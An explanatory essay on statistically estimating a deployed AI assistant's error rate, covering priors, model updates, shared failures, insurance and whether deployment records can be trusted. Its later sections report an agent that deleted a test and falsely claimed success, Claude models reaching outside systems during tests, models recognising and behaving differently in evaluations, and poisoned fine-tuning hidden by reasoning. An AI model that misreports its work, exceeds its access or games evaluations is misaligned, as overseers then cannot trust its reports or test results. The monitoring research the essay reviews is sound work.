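The company can start its own estimate from the measured rates. At 0.86 changes a year, the chance of at least one change reaches 5% after about three weeks. At the rate in the 2026 study, that chance would be about 17% over the four weeks in which reviewers read the 400 conversations.

Suppose the company allows a 5% chance that the assistant changed after conversation 300. It also needs a prior for the error rate of a changed assistant. A Beta(1, 9) prior has a mean of 10% and carries only as much weight as ten conversations, so the rate could be almost anything from near zero to 30%.

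**Step 1.** Find how probable the ten errors in the last 100 conversations are in each case, averaged over all the error rates that the prior allows. For a Beta(α, β) prior, the probability of x errors in n conversations is

C(n, x) × B(α + x, β + n − x) / B(α, β)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to place x errors among n conversations and B is the beta function. The 2% prior gives 0.000114. The prior for a changed assistant gives 0.0369.

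**Step 2.** Divide the second figure by the first. The data favour a change by about 320 to 1.

**Step 3.** Multiply by the prior odds:

(0.05 / 0.95) × 320 ≈ 17

Odds of 17 to 1 are a probability of 17/18, or about 94%.

**Step 4** is to average the two estimates. If the assistant has changed, its expected error rate is (1 + 10) / (10 + 100), or 10%. Otherwise it is the 2.9% calculated above.

0.94 × 10% + 0.06 × 2.9% ≈ 9.6%

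Adding the first 300 conversations to the record of the unchanged assistant makes little difference. The data then favour a change by about 440 to 1, and the estimate is 9.7%.

The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of errors in the last 100 conversations.

| Errors in the last 100 | Estimate without a possible change | Probability of a change | Estimate with a possible change |
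|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 2.2% | 3.4% | 2.3% |
| 6 | 2.5% | 15% | 3.1% |
| 8 | 2.7% | 60% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 2.9% | 94% | 9.6% |

The ordinary credibility estimate rises by 0.11 percentage points for every extra error, whether it is the third or the tenth. It can't signal a change because its statistical model doesn't include the possibility of one. If the company adds that possibility, the estimate stays close to the ordinary one while the record looks normal and moves quickly towards the new data when it doesn't.

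But the result depends on what the company assumes about changes:

| Assumed chance of a change | Assumed error rate after a change | Odds from the data | Probability of a change | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Mean 10%, Beta(1, 9) | 320 | 94% | 9.6% |
| 0.5% | Mean 10%, Beta(1, 9) | 320 | 62% | 7.3% |
| 5% | Mean 2%, Beta(1, 49) | 49 | 72% | 6.1% |
| 5% | Same as earlier deployments | 1 | 5% | 2.9% |

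The second row may be more realistic than the first, because the monitoring studies counted every detectable change, and most of those may not have affected error rates. If only one in ten did, the 5% becomes 0.5%. The last row is the actuary's restart. Someone who expects a changed assistant to resemble the earlier deployments can't learn from ten errors that it has changed, because they would expect the same number of errors either way. The 2.9% therefore rests on a strong assumption about the size of changes, even though the formula has no term for it.

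The 94% is also too high if the company chose conversation 300 because the record got worse there. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) avoids this by allowing a change at every observation, with a probability called the hazard. If the company spreads its 5% evenly over 400 conversations, the hazard is 1 in 8,000. If the early errors are evenly spaced and the late ones fall at conversations 310, 320 and so on, the data are only about 50 times as likely with a change at some point as with no change. The probability of a change is then about 73%, and the estimate is nearly 8%.

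A dated notice from the supplier would remove this penalty. If the company knew that the model had changed after conversation 300, and thought there was a 50% chance that such an update would change the error rate, the probability would be over 99%. Suppliers seldom give enough information for this. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine model providers, and none published enough for an outsider to check that the model now in service is the one that was evaluated for safety. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers log every change to a prompt, tool or other component within a fixed time.

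### Discounting the old record

In the changepoint calculation, the old record counts either in full or not at all. Many updates probably fall in between, with the new assistant resembling the old one without being identical to it. Statisticians who design clinical trials have the same problem when they want to use patients from an earlier trial. Their usual tool is the power prior, which Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen introduced in 2000:

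prior for the new rate ∝ (likelihood of the old data)^a₀ × initial prior

The discount, a₀, ranges from 0, where the old data count for nothing, to 1, where they count in full. For error rates, the power prior multiplies the old numbers of errors and conversations by a₀, so at a discount of 0.5, 300 conversations with six errors count as 150 with three.

The company could discount everything it knew before the update, which is worth 783 + 300 = 1,083 conversations with 21.66 errors. With Beta(1, 9) as the initial prior, the estimate is

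(1 + 21.66 × a₀ + 10) / (10 + 1,083 × a₀ + 100)

| Discount a₀ | Old record counts as | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,083 conversations | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 542 | 3.4% |
| 0.1 | 108 | 6.0% |
| 0.01 | 11 | 9.3% |
| 0 | 0 | 10.0% |

Halving the old record's weight hardly helps, because 542 old conversations still outnumber the 100 new ones. A company that wants the new data to dominate has to discount the old record heavily.

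### Setting the discount

One way to set a₀ is to ask how much updates usually change the error rate. Suppose an update moves it up or down by a random amount with variance δ. The average of n₀ old conversations has sampling variance v/n₀, and as evidence about the new rate it has variance v/n₀ + δ. The power prior gives it variance (v/n₀)/a₀. Setting the two equal gives

a₀ = C / (C + n₀), where C = v/δ

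This has the same form as Bühlmann's weight, but it decreases as the old record grows. The old record's value, a₀ × n₀, never exceeds C, however many conversations it contains. With v at 0.019575, C is 3,132 conversations if updates typically move the error rate by 0.25 percentage points, 783 if they move it by 0.5 and 196 if they move it by 1.

Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives a similar limit by asking which discount best predicts the new data. For an error rate the limit is 1/(2D), where D is the KL divergence between the old and new rates. If the rate has gone from 2% to 10%,

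D = 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.10) + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.90) = 0.051

and the limit is about 10 conversations, even if the company had reviewed a million. For a change from 2% to 3% it is about 257.

According to Reznik, it's better to discount the whole old record than to keep a small part of it at full weight, because the discounted average is less noisy. The discount doesn't need to shrink as new conversations arrive, since they outweigh the old ones. That holds only if the new error rate is stable; if it drifts, the company should discount the new record too, as in Jones and Gerber's formula.

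The formula requires the size of the change, which the company doesn't know. Reznik argues that an estimate within a factor of ten is good enough, because predictions lose little accuracy when the discount is slightly wrong. But large errors can matter, and by his own expression for the loss, a weight ten times too high produces nearly five times the loss of one ten times too low. In one of his exact calculations, 1,000 old cases have a success rate of 30% and the new cases have a rate of 50%. Giving the old cases full weight produces about 21 times the loss of the best discount. An operator who is unsure should therefore lean towards trusting the old record less.

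The discount can also be estimated from the data. Some methods base it on a test of whether the old and new data are compatible, which in the company's case would leave almost nothing of the old record. Others treat a₀ as an unknown with its own prior. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (Pawel, Aust and colleagues, 2022) shows that these methods can discount old data heavily but hardly ever keep them at close to full weight. If every value of a₀ is equally likely beforehand, its average is 0.5. Even when the two records are enormous and agree perfectly, the average rises only to 0.6. In two real trials of the drug fidaxomicin, with outcome rates of 71.5% and 70.9%, the distribution of a₀ hardly changed.

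They suggest the reason is the number of datasets. An old record and a new one provide only one observation of how far two records can differ, however many conversations each contains. The company therefore can't learn from one update how much updates usually change its assistant. It needs the error rates before and after several updates, with sampling noise subtracted, as when estimating K from a portfolio.

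A company without such a history can measure the change more directly by giving the new assistant old questions. If its answers are equivalent to the old ones in 99% of cases, the error rate on those questions can't have changed by more than one percentage point. Assuming a typical change of one full point is therefore cautious, and it lets the old record count for up to 196 conversations. The comparison has to cover the content of the answers. Abbas and colleagues propose a simpler statistic, the share of requests on which two versions choose a different kind of outcome, such as answering or escalating, but they point out that it misses cases where a wrong answer replaces a right one.

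Drug regulators expect a company to decide in advance how much to rely on earlier trials. The US FDA's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), covers this kind of borrowing. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, explains that sponsors should justify their priors and work out beforehand how often the design would lead to a wrong conclusion. Before an update, the operator of an AI model could likewise fix the discount on the old record and simulate what the operator would conclude if the update did no harm or doubled the error rate.

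A single discount may not suit every kind of fault. Chishti (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, compared several versions of language models and found that tests aimed at particular risks could reveal deterioration that overall scores missed. If an update changed how the assistant looks up customer records, the company might give its old record on refund answers half weight but its record on leaks only one-tenth weight. The 400 conversations without a leak would then count as 40, and the 95% upper confidence limit on the leak rate would rise from 0.75% to about 7%.

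## Which earlier systems should supply the prior

The assistant's 2% prior came from the company's earlier deployments, and the spread of 0.5 percentage points between them set K at 783. An insurer can estimate such figures from thousands of policyholders, but an AI operator usually has only a handful of earlier systems. It must either rely on those few records or use data from systems less like its own.

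### Sensitivity to the spread

The table repeats the credibility calculation for 16 errors in 400 conversations, changing only the assumed standard deviation between deployments.

| Spread between deployments | K | Weight on the record | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 3,135 | 0.11 | 2.2% |
| 0.5 points | 783 | 0.34 | 2.7% |
| 1 point | 195 | 0.67 | 3.3% |

Doubling the spread divides K by about four. Suppose the company restricts any assistant whose estimated error rate is above 3%. It would restrict this one if it believed the spread was 1 point, but not if it believed either of the smaller figures. The decision changes at a spread of about 0.7 points.

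The spread matters this much only because the observed error rate is twice the prior mean. If reviewers had found eight errors instead of 16, the two would be equal and the estimate would be 2% in every row.

### Why a few systems give a poor estimate

Five deployments provide only five observations of how much deployments differ. Suppose the company somehow knew their underlying error rates exactly and found a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If such rates are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true spread is wide:

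| Earlier deployments | 95% interval for the spread | Resulting estimate for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 to 1.44 points | 2.3% to 3.6% |
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.91 points | 2.4% to 3.3% |
| 20 | 0.38 to 0.73 points | 2.5% to 3.0% |
| 100 | 0.44 to 0.58 points | 2.6% to 2.8% |

The company would need about 20 earlier deployments before the uncertainty about the spread stopped affecting its decision. In practice it would need more, because it has to estimate each deployment's rate from a sample. With five deployments and 1,000 reviewed conversations from each, subtracting the sampling noise would leave an estimated variance of zero or less about one time in five, even if the true spread was 0.5 points.

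According to Gau, Gangopadhyay and Han (2008), actuaries traditionally use a single estimate of the variances without considering how much it might vary from sample to sample. *Interval Estimation of the Credibility Factor*, their 2008 paper, instead treats the variances as unknowns with their own distributions, which gives a range for Z as well as a best estimate.

The company can do a simple version of this by starting with a probability of one third for each of the three spreads in the first table. Sixteen errors are about three times as likely with a spread of 1 point as with 0.25, because such a bad record would be more surprising if deployments were much alike. The probability of the largest spread therefore rises to 53%, and that of the smallest falls to 17%. Weighting the three estimates by these probabilities gives an average of 2.95%, just below the company's limit. The answer still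 depends on the three equal starting probabilities, which the company made up.

### Earlier versions and other customers' deployments

The company's own earlier versions are the most natural source, because they served the same customers and perhaps were checked by the same reviewers. But a plain average ignores the order of the versions. Suppose the last five had error rates of 2.6%, 2.3%, 2.0%, 1.7% and 1.4%. Their mean is 2% and their standard deviation is 0.47 points, almost the same as the company's figures. Anyone who saw the sequence would expect the next version to be close to 1.1%, and would find a record of 4% much more alarming than someone who saw only the mean and standard deviation.

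Some evidence points to such a trend across the industry. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of usage grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years. The paper warns that the data are noisy and mix very different kinds of incident, so nobody should scale a prior by that figure. The decline is still a reason to distrust an average that gives old systems full weight.

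If the supplier or an insurer will share the data, the prior can draw on other customers' deployments of the same model, which are recent and far more numerous. But Trout and colleagues point out that two systems built on one model can fail in very different ways, depending on their prompts, safeguards, document retrieval and setting. A rival's assistant that only answers questions about opening hours is poor evidence about one that issues refunds.

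Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that an insurer should compare roles instead of models. A role has a fixed type of task and limited permissions. They prove that an insurer can learn from a finite number of records only if something limits what the system might do, which a role does. For the company, the comparable systems would be support assistants allowed to take the same actions.

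A narrower class contains fewer systems, though. Suppose 100 deployments of all kinds have a mean error rate of 2% and a spread of 1 point, and the five support assistants among them have the same mean and a spread of 0.5 points. The full group gives an estimate between 3.2% and 3.5%, and the support assistants give one between 2.3% and 3.6%. The full group's estimate is more precise, but it applies only if we know nothing about the assistant except that it runs on this model.

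### Other developers' models and pre-release tests

Records from other developers' models would show how much error rates vary between suppliers, which deployments of a single model cannot show. But these models' errors are less independent than one might expect from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the other, which covered 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

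Having the same developer added only about seven percentage points to agreement on the larger leaderboard, and having the same architecture added about eight. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after allowing for these factors. The best alternatives to the company's model may therefore be among the least independent comparisons. But the study measured which wrong answers models give, and models could agree on wrong answers without having similar error rates.

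Pre-release tests examine the right system, but their mix of tasks may differ from the mix in use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, correct for this by weighting test scores by how often each kind of task occurs in use. They report that GPT-4o answered 91% of questions correctly on one reading test and 55% on another. Its expected success rate would be 87% if nine tenths of the questions in use resembled the first test, and 59% if nine tenths resembled the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%, so the mix would matter little. The 55% may be a mistake, because the paper elsewhere ranks GPT-4o second of four models overall, while the reported scores would put it last.

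Weighting doesn't help if the model behaves differently under test. OpenAI's simulated conversations used a realistic mix and still badly underestimated calculator hacking. A company can allow for this by keeping its past forecasts and comparing them with later results. It then uses the new test result as the mean of the prior, and the usual size of its forecast errors in place of the spread between deployments. If tests had typically missed the later error rate by 1 percentage point, a forecast of 2% would get a K of 195, so the model's own record would outweigh the forecast after 195 cases.

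### Failures that deployments share

Car insurance works partly because one driver's crash seldom causes another's, but deployments of a single AI model can all get worse on the same day. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together supply more than 80% of the market for such models. They cite the update that made GPT-4o too flattering as an example of a flaw introduced by one supplier. A security hole in a widely used tool, or a court ruling that makes operators liable for more kinds of harm, would also affect many deployments at once.

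A standard formula measures how much evidence is lost. Suppose the error rates of k deployments each have variance s², and every pair has correlation ρ, which is 0 for unrelated rates and 1 for rates that always move together. The variance of their average is

(s²/k) × (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Independent deployments would give the same variance if there were only this many of them:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

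| Correlation ρ | Effective number, 50 deployments | Effective number, 5,000 deployments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 0.05 | 14.5 | 19.9 |
| 0.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.2, five thousand deployments are worth no more than five independent ones.

The right value of ρ for support assistants is hard to guess. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. Those figures probably overstate how similar the models are, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. Two forecasters who always answered "50%" would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had learned from entirely different sources.

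Shared failures also make deployments look too much alike. A fault that raises every error rate by the same amount doesn't change the differences between them, so the observed spread is only about s × √(1 − ρ). If the full spread, s, is 1 point and ρ is 0.75, the observed spread is 0.5 points, and an operator would calculate a K of 783. That value suits another deployment of the same model, but for a deployment of a different model K should be 195 or less. According to the first table, using 783 there instead would lower the estimate from 3.3% to 2.7%.

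The same formula applies to conversations within the assistant's own record. Suppose the reviewers read 20 conversations a day for 20 days, and errors on the same day have a correlation of 0.05, perhaps because a help page was out of date. The 400 conversations then carry as much information as 400 / (1 + 19 × 0.05), or about 205, independent ones. The weight on the record drops from 0.34 to 0.21, and the estimate drops from 2.7% to 2.4%.

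Xu and colleagues model shared failure as a rare event that affects everyone. If deployments normally have an error rate of 2%, but in 5% of months a faulty update raises them all to 10%, the standard deviation of the average rate across a very large number of deployments is

√(0.05 × 0.95) × (10% − 2%) ≈ 1.7 percentage points

Adding customers can't reduce this figure, so an insurer has to hold more capital, buy reinsurance or refuse to cover the shared event. Trout and colleagues report that insurers of AI agents now mostly exclude large failures at the model's supplier and set low limits, at most about $50 million. These exclusions are hard to enforce because an adjuster often can't tell whether a wrong answer came from the model or from the way the customer set it up. They also leave the shared risk with the operator, which has to include it in its own estimate.

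### What insurers do without claims histories

AI agents can take actions such as moving money or deleting files, and insurers have few past claims to help them price the risk. The actuary James Li writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that how to price it is unsettled. Agents leave little record of what they did, and the same agent may act differently the next time.

Trout and colleagues don't expect claims data to solve the problem by themselves. The length of the tasks that agents can complete has been doubling about every four months, so data go out of date within months. They propose a premium of

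severity × probability × exposure × adjustments / (1 − profit margin)

where the adjustments cover the system's design, the industry and the risk of shared failure. Severity can come from similar human mistakes, since a chatbot that copies protected text creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does. Deliberate attempts to break the system help to show how bad the worst losses might be. Exposure would ideally be measured use of the AI, because a firm's revenue says little about how much work its agents do.

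They propose estimating the probability from tests under realistic conditions, which would serve as "quasi-actuarial data" until there are enough claims. The prior would then come from tests of the system itself instead of from other systems. They do not compare such test-based probabilities with later claims.

Xu and colleagues tested a pricing method on simulated losses from an artificial portfolio of 25,000 pieces of work. The method priced each piece of work by the customer, the task and the trace, which is the log of the agent's actions. Its prices were wrong by $569 on average, compared with $17,700 for a price based only on the product. Under the product-only price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 for each piece of work, and some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000.

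Much of that improvement is built into the test, because fixed rules calculated the "true" losses from the same customer, task and trace that the method used to set its price. Experts accepted 295 of the 300 labels they reviewed, which suggests that the rules are sensible, but there were no settled claims to check the dollar amounts against. In a check on 5,000 real coding runs, the trace score ranked a riskier run above a safer one only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

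The method also performed well for types of customer it hadn't seen. Xu and colleagues set prices using three types of customer and tested them on the fourth, with losses calculated for 1,000 real coding traces. The error was 69% to 99.6% lower than with a single product price. The improvement was smallest for financial customers, who had the largest potential losses and only 41 traces. Borrowed experience was therefore least accurate for the customers who differed most from the rest, even though the test favours the method.

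### One rough prior or a range

Insurers can work with a rough prior because premiums change gradually as the prior changes. If the company's insurer charged in proportion to the estimated error rate, moving from the smallest spread in the first table to the largest would raise the premium by half. A wrong choice would cost one side some money, and the insurer could correct it at renewal. Trout and colleagues cite nuclear power as evidence that experts can set such a prior with very little data. By the 1970s, insurers had estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which a later study found to be the right order of magnitude. A government report of the time had estimated one per 20,000.

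Those insurers had their own engineers and inspected the plants. Trout and colleagues chose the case to encourage AI insurance. An estimate within a factor of ten is also too rough for an operator with a fixed limit. The values of K in the first table differ by a factor of 16 and lead to opposite decisions.

Hong and Martin (2022) argue in *Imprecise credibility theory* that actuaries usually lack the information to justify exact values for the prior and should report an interval instead. If the company allows any spread from 0.25 to 1 percentage point and any prior mean from 1.5% to 2.5%, its estimate is between 1.9% and 3.4%. The limit falls within that interval, so whether the estimate exceeds it depends on the choice of prior. After 4,000 conversations with the same 4% error rate, the interval would be 3.1% to 3.9%, entirely above the limit, and the company could act without choosing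 an exact prior.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply the same idea to language models at several levels. They treat the success rates of related kinds of task, such as two sorts of programming, as drawn from one distribution, so the estimate for a task with little data also uses data from related tasks. That distribution has a mean and a strength, and the strength serves as K. The assessor gives ranges for the settings that determine the mean and strength, and the method reports every resulting estimate.

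They compared it with three single-prior methods on simulated data from 1,900 tasks. The true success rate was 58.6%, and the methods were given the correct mix of tasks.

| Method | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Flat prior, no borrowing | 57.8% | 54.9% to 60.6% |
| Prior centred on the true rates | 58.0% | 55.4% to 60.4% |
| Borrowing, single prior | 57.5% | 54.6% to 60.1% |
| Borrowing, range of priors | 57.4% to 58.2% | 54.5% to 61.0% |

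The range of central estimates missed the true rate because it reflects only disagreement between priors, not chance variation in the sample. The 90% interval, which includes both, contained the true rate for every method. Disagreement between the priors mattered little here, at 0.8 points in an interval 6.5 points wide. The choice of prior matters much more for the assistant, because its record conflicts with its prior and contains only 16 errors.

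Someone also has to choose the endpoints of the range. In one example, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe moderate confidence in a success rate of 80% to 90% as equivalent to 30 to 100 observations. With those figures as K, the assistant's estimated error rate would be 3.6% to 3.9%, well over the limit. But at a success rate of 85%, such a prior allows rates to differ by about 4 to 6 points, which would make no sense for deployments with a mean error rate of 2%. If the company allowed any spread from 0.1 to 2 points, the interval would be 2.0% to 3.8%, only slightly narrower than the gap between the prior and the record.

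Waiting for the interval to settle the question can also take a long time. With a prior mean of 2% and the smallest spread in the first table, the estimate reaches 3% only after 3,135 conversations at a 4% error rate. Reaching that total would take another 27 weeks at 100 reviews a week. A trade body could instead publish one mean and one K for support assistants, and every operator would have an answer immediately. The figures would be wrong for some operators, but none could choose its prior after seeing a bad record.

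## Whether the deployment record can be believed

The company could resolve doubts about its prior by reading more conversations, but only if its reviewers notice the errors in them. Every method described so far treats the outcomes that reviewers record as a fair sample of what the assistant does and will go on doing. If the true error rate is 4% and reviewers notice only half of all errors, the recorded rate will approach 2% as they read more conversations.

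The company's prior is also 2%, so the record would seem to confirm it from the start. A correct prior of 4% would only delay the mistake. With the same spread of 0.5 percentage points between deployments, K would be 1,535, and the table shows what would happen on average.

| Conversations reviewed | Weight on the record | Estimate | Typical error according to the formula | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
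| 0 | 0 | 4.0% | 0.50 points | 0 |
| 400 | 0.21 | 3.6% | 0.45 points | 0.4 points |
| 4,000 | 0.72 | 2.6% | 0.26 points | 1.4 points |
| 40,000 | 0.96 | 2.1% | 0.10 points | 1.9 points |

The estimate gets steadily worse as the reviewers read more, while the company has more and more reason to think it precise.

Unnoticed errors also weaken the other methods. If the error rate doubled from 2% to 4% while the share of errors noticed fell from all to half, the recorded rate would stay at 2% and no drift alarm would go off. An engineer who retrains the assistant has no corrections for the errors that nobody noticed, and may even use those answers as good examples. A reliability assessor who sees no recorded leaks in 400 conversations can rule out leak rates above 0.75% only if reviewers recognise every leak. If they recognise half, the assessor can rule out only rates above 1.5%, or 150 leaks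 a week.

### Errors that nobody notices

Some errors go unnoticed because an AI agent misreports its own work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with programming agents and found a severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them. In one session the agent failed to convert a test to a new format, deleted it, and then reported that it had converted the tests. The company's reviewers will miss errors like this if they accept "I've issued your refund" without checking the payment system.

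Even someone looking for dishonesty can be fooled. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, LessWrong forum contributor peralice (2026) describes skimming attempts by Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 that a grader had marked as cheating. At first peralice suspected bugs in the grader, because the model's explanations looked honest. But the numbers in the explanations differed slightly from those in the model's code, by enough to matter.

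A search can also miss whole groups of cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security tests that should have had no internet connection. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed and that Anthropic came across while gathering files for an outside evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That's reassuring, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16.

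The exposure can be wrong as well. Jang had to estimate how many of Waymo's miles belonged to each city, and if that division is off, more crash data won't correct it. The company would have a similar problem if a fifth of its 400 conversations were trial chats by its own staff. If all 16 errors came from the other 320, the error rate for real customers would be 5% instead of 4%.

### Outcomes that arrive late

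Reviewers can't record an outcome that hasn't happened yet. A customer who got a wrong answer about a refund may not complain until the money fails to arrive. Suppose every error eventually leads to a complaint, and a quarter of the complaints usually come within a week. If the latest 100 conversations have produced three complaints after one week, dividing three by a quarter gives an estimate of 12 errors.

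An estimate from three complaints is very noisy. Insurers, who also wait a long time for some claims, often use the Bornhuetter–Ferguson method, which adds only the late errors that one would expect from the prior. Two errors would be normal in 100 conversations, and three quarters of them would surface after the first week:

3 + 0.75 × 2 = 4.5 errors

This is another credibility estimate, with a weight of 0.25 on the 12% and 0.75 on the 2%. It assumes that complaints arrive as quickly as they used to.

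While they wait, operators can also watch for signs of trouble that don't depend on outcomes. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, lists seven kinds of these proxies, including shifts in a model's inputs, shifts in its scores and disagreement between models. He tested three kinds on about 590,000 transactions from a fraud dataset, simulating delays of 30 to 180 days in learning which were fraudulent. The proxies detected every change he introduced into the inputs, but none of the changes in which transactions were fraudulent when the inputs looked the same as before. No test of the inputs alone could detect that kind of change, which fraudsters try to bring about.

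Confidence-based performance estimation, which Kivimäki and colleagues studied in 2025, tries to estimate the error rate itself. As Solozobov explains, it assumes that the model is calibrated, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The expected number of errors is then the sum of the model's doubts. Suppose the assistant answers 900 questions with 99% confidence and 100 with 89%:

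900 × 0.01 + 100 × 0.11 = 20 errors, or 2%

If customers start asking harder questions and the less confident group grows to 300, the estimate rises to 4% before anyone has checked an answer. But if the company changes its refund policy and the assistant keeps giving the old answer with 99% confidence, the estimate doesn't change. Solozobov objects that calibration tends to fail when the right answers change, which is when the operator most needs the estimate.

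Calibration alone isn't enough either. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* finds that the calibration of recent AI agents has improved noticeably, but their ability to predict which tasks they will fail has improved only on some benchmarks. An assistant that gave every answer with 98% confidence and was right 98% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would still be 98% after the questions got harder.

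### A shift that reasoning kept out of the answers

Operators who can't wait for outcomes can ask the model a fixed set of questions at regular intervals. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that most such tests lack the checks a laboratory would make on new scales. The laboratory would weigh the same object twice to see how much the reading varies, then weigh objects of known weight.

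Kaplan tested two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase. The main questions tested for self-interest, meaning whether a model would accept more resources, access or autonomy than its task needed. Each of the 30 questions had six wordings, and another model classified the answers. Different wordings of the same question tend to get similar answers, so Kaplan counted 30 independent questions instead of 180.

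Each model answered all the questions twice, with nothing changed between rounds, to check whether the results were repeatable. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the share of acceptable answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two rounds. The 95% interval for this difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance.

For the known weights, he replaced a chosen share of the correct answers to 6,000 medical questions with subtly harmful ones, then trained the models further on the resulting set. He compared each result with a version of the model trained only on correct answers. This comparison matters because even training on correct answers had side effects. With reasoning off, the Qwen model trained on them had a refusal rate for harmful requests 31 percentage points lower than the original's.

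With the self-interest questions, a shift had to be about 3 points to be detected 80% of the time for Qwen with reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama. Halving these thresholds would take four times as many questions. A better classifier would hardly help, because most of the noise came from the models' own randomness. Detecting a small change in the rate of a rare fault takes far more data. Kaplan calculates that telling a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% requires about 4,000 independent answers from each version. By the same formula, the company would need about 1,140 conversations with each of two assistants to tell a rate of 2% from one of 4%.

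The table gives Qwen's results. The middle columns show the change in acceptable answers about self-interest, in percentage points, and the last two show how often the model gave harmful answers to new medical questions.

| Harmful share of training data | Self-interest, reasoning on | Self-interest, reasoning off | Harmful advice, reasoning on | Harmful advice, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
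| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

The model trained on 75% harmful answers was indistinguishable from the one trained on correct advice when reasoning was on, but the same weights produced a shift of 30 points when it was off. Kaplan also measured the models' internal activity along a direction associated with seeking power. In the 75% model, this activity had moved 71% of the way to its position in the fully harmful version, so the training had changed the model even though its answers with reasoning didn't show it.

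In a separate run at 75%, allowing just 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the shift from 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler also seemed to reduce the shift, but the effect was smaller and less certain. Bad reasoning followed by an acceptable answer made up less than 2% of the replies, so the model was rarely planning something bad and then writing a good answer. Reasoning may have reduced the shift because the harmful examples contained none, so the training mainly changed how the model answers directly.

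An operator's record describes a model under particular settings. If the operator had reviewed 40,000 conversations with reasoning on, Z would be close to 1, but the record could still be almost useless for predicting how the model would behave if someone turned reasoning off to save money. Anthropic made a similar but milder change when it lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code.

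It is unclear how far this result extends. Kaplan studied two small models, tested most doses only once, and caused the changes deliberately instead of observing a supplier's updates.

### Models that recognise tests

Two other models rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7, on average, for how likely they were to come from a test rather than a real user. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, then knowing that a case is a test helps predict its outcome, so test cases aren't exchangeable with cases in use.

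Current models often consider whether they are being evaluated. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of the runs of one test Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

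Models may behave better in tests than in use. peralice found some evidence of this by adding one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that they were in a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed (57% and 53%). peralice calls the result tentative and chose this line because it looked the most revealing in earlier work, so the effect may well be smaller elsewhere.

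Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real work. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents at OpenAI responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged what a test was about. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right objective or a wrong one moved its results substantially in opposite directions.

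The two findings may be compatible, because peralice told the model both that it was being tested and that the test was about its behaviour. The second detail is a strong hint at the objective.

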